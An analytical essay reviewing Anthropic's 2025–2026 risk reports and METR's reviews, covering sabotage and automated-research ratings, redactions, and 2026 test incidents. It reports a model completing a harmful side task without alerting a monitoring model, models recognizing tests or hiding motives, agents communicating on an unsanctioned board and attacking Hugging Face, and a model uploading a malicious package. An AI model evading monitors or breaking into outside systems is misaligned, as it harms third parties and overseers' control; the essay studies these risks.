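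People with much better information also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who recommended risk reports, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### One developer's ratings

Nobody can score a risk rating such as "very low" in the same way, because a year without a catastrophe does little to distinguish a low risk from a much higher one. The chance of such a year is 99% if the annual risk is 1%, and still 90% if it is 10%. Anthropic's ratings also have no probabilities attached, because in 2025 its staff did not think they understood the risks well enough to agree on any. But outsiders can check whether the evidence supported each rating and whether its assumptions held.

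| Threat | Pilot report, 2025 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A model takes harmful actions its developer did not intend** | Very low, but not completely negligible | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| **AI automates research** | Not covered | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| **Known chemical or biological weapons** | Not covered | Very low but not negligible | Raised, but no higher than low |
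| **New chemical or biological weapons** | Not covered | Low, with substantial uncertainty | No rise reported |

The pilot report covered "sabotage," which Anthropic (2025) defined as a model's own misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe. It focused on Claude Opus 4 and rested on three claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. In one test, Opus 4 had to complete a harmful side task without alerting a second AI model monitoring it. It succeeded 26% of the time when it could reason privately, and never when the second model could read its extended reasoning.

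Anthropic wanted the assessment to cover later models too, so it listed 13 claims and the kind of event that would cast doubt on each. One such event was a new model whose reasoning had improved by at least as much as the best models gained in three months of early 2025. Another was a model with gains equal to a fivefold increase in training compute. The assessment still covered Claude Opus 4.1, a moderate upgrade. It did not cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, partly because they were more likely to recognize that someone was testing them, and it could hardly have covered a stronger model released later. Anthropic had released both Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 before it finished the report.

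This list was still useful because it made the assessment's limits explicit, so Anthropic could tell at once that it had to look at Sonnet 4.5 again. But the limits are tight. At 1.9 times the 2025 pace, a developer makes what was three months of progress in about seven weeks, so its models would outgrow such an assessment in that time.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low, and that it would be low for other models within the stated limits. METR was less sure that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad goals, because it thought a model might learn to recognize a test or conceal a motive without reasoning about it in words. Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to keep incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning.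 When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 much the same sabotage risk rating as before, although the new model could do many tasks that take a human specialist hours. METR agreed again in March but considered several of the supporting claims weak, and it noticed some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That evidence could not have existed when the model came out, so the case for releasing it was weaker then than it was by the time of METR's review.

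The rating for automated research had the least support. Opus 4.6 had solved or nearly solved most of one internal set of AI research tasks. It scored 0.613 on a second set, and Anthropic had said that only a score below 0.6 would rule out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Since the two sets could no longer show that the model fell short of that level, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees. It reported that none of them thought the company could turn the model into a replacement for such a researcher within three months. Anthropic also judged, with low confidence, that progress had been steady.

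In May, METR concluded that this evidence was inadequate. The sample was small, people are known to answer such questions unreliably, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of any reports of a field being automated. By then the question was partly out of date, because the February report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

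### The August report and the dispute over acceleration

Anthropic's second full risk report, published on August 14, 2026, covered events up to July 15. Two of the four ratings went up, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for misaligned behavior rose from "very low" to "low." The rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose because Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters against them. Anthropic had introduced those filters in May 2025, so the gap must have been open when it wrote the February report.

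It is harder to tell whether the rating for automated research changed. ai.rud.is describes it as staying at "low," but Anthropic's February report used both "low" and "very low" for this risk, with "very low" in the summary table. The categories also changed. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* lists three in the August report, with the two kinds of weapons combined and sabotage replaced by "misalignment in high-stakes settings." If both the wording and the categories change, readers cannot tell how much of a change in rating comes from a change in the danger.

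The evidence on automated research had become weaker because the models scored too high on Anthropic's best tests for the results to show further progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's main codebases. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

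METR disagreed in November, after reading both the public and private versions of the August report. It thought the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR published this review the same day as its study of the company's research, which found that progress had roughly doubled.

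The doubling METR measured, with data up to October, includes every cause of faster progress, while Anthropic was describing only the effect of AI as of July. Infobae reports METR's rough estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, a little less than a doubling. The November figures alone therefore do not show that Anthropic's statement was false at the time. METR's criticism rests on other evidence, much of which is not public.

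The study supported METR's objection from May. Research at Anthropic had sped up mainly because AI was assisting people rather than replacing them. An assessment of full automation alone would not have detected this.

Staff surveys can establish little about how much AI speeds up progress. In February, the median employee in Anthropic's survey estimated that Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. In informal polls in October, employees using the best internal model gave an average estimate of about 12 times, but the measured pace of progress had only about doubled. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little thought and partly because a company speeds up less than its individual employees do.

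Anthropic gave METR 11 weeks of access to sensitive data and about 15 interviews with key staff. In return, Anthropic could remove anything from the public version of METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In 2025, Anthropic made only small redactions to the pilot report, and METR considered them justified.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and increase the risks by showing other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods,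 but a less convincing reason for the public to accept a rating, because outsiders will see less of the evidence of acceleration as it gets stronger.

The reviews also arrive late. METR published its reviews of the automated research sections about ten weeks after the February report and twelve weeks after the August one. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before the second review appeared, and announced Fable 5.2 four days after it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz is still glad to have the reports. He was skeptical at first but found that Anthropic disclosed alarming information, including its own mistakes, that it could have withheld.

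### Incidents that nobody had listed

In the summer of 2026, models under test at four companies broke into real outside systems. In the largest case, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

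Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July 30 and September 9. It had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment but judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered companies' systems during tests.

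Anthropic's earlier reports had not described a model attacking a stranger's computers because it took them for part of an exercise. The pilot report listed nine pathways to catastrophe and the February report listed eight, including a model copying itself out of the company, planting hidden flaws in code and misleading governments. But the reports were about catastrophes, which these incidents were not. Anthropic had also admitted in February that researchers do not understand the full range of such risks well, though it believed that its pathways, and others like them, covered the vast majority.

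One assumption in the February report looks wrong in hindsight. Anthropic accepted small-scale use of new models before it had finished assessing them, provided that someone was overseeing or monitoring any model able to affect the real world. A company can break that condition without knowing it if its testers wrongly believe that a model is cut off from the internet and so see no reason to watch for real attacks.

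METR had seen the general danger by January 2025, when it argued that models could be dangerous before their public release and that testing them just before release was not enough. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployment," in which AI agents run outside their developer's control. The four companies that took part, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, were the same four whose models later entered outside systems. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

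Assessors were therefore concerned with the right kind of risk, but they did not predict these incidents in their published warnings. The Reactor Safety Study had a similar record with Three Mile Island. The incidents also limit what METR could infer in March from weeks of trouble-free public use of Opus 4.6, because they happened in tests, mostly with other models, rather than in customers' use.

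### Three reasons to revise an estimate

A risk rating can rise because the model has become more capable, the first assessment contained an error, or someone has found a gap in the safeguards, and each of these causes calls for a different response.

When a new model is more capable, the old estimate can still be correct for the old model. Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned behavior in August, probably mostly because its models had improved a great deal since February. The company needs a new estimate but does not have to doubt its earlier ones.

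An error in the assessment casts doubt on every estimate that used the same method. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer was trivial, but its focus on full automation mattered more, because the same reasoning would have kept leading to reassuring answers while research sped up. An error doesn't necessarily make the rating wrong, though. In May, for example, METR rejected the argument but accepted the conclusion.

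A gap in the safeguards means that the risk was higher than anyone thought for as long as the gap was open, even if no model changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's tests show its filter missing 0.5% of requests for help with a weapon. It then discovers that 5% of requests had been bypassing the filter altogether. The share that got through was:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 5.5%

That is 11 times the estimate, and testing the filter itself could not have revealed it. The developer has to correct its old estimate, search its records for misuse during that period and look for other gaps it has missed. The eleven-month gap is also evidence about how long the next one might last.

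The test incidents involved all three. The models had become capable enough to break into real companies, the assessors had not listed this kind of accident, and at Anthropic the barrier between the test and the internet was missing. Correcting the network settings would fix only the missing barrier.
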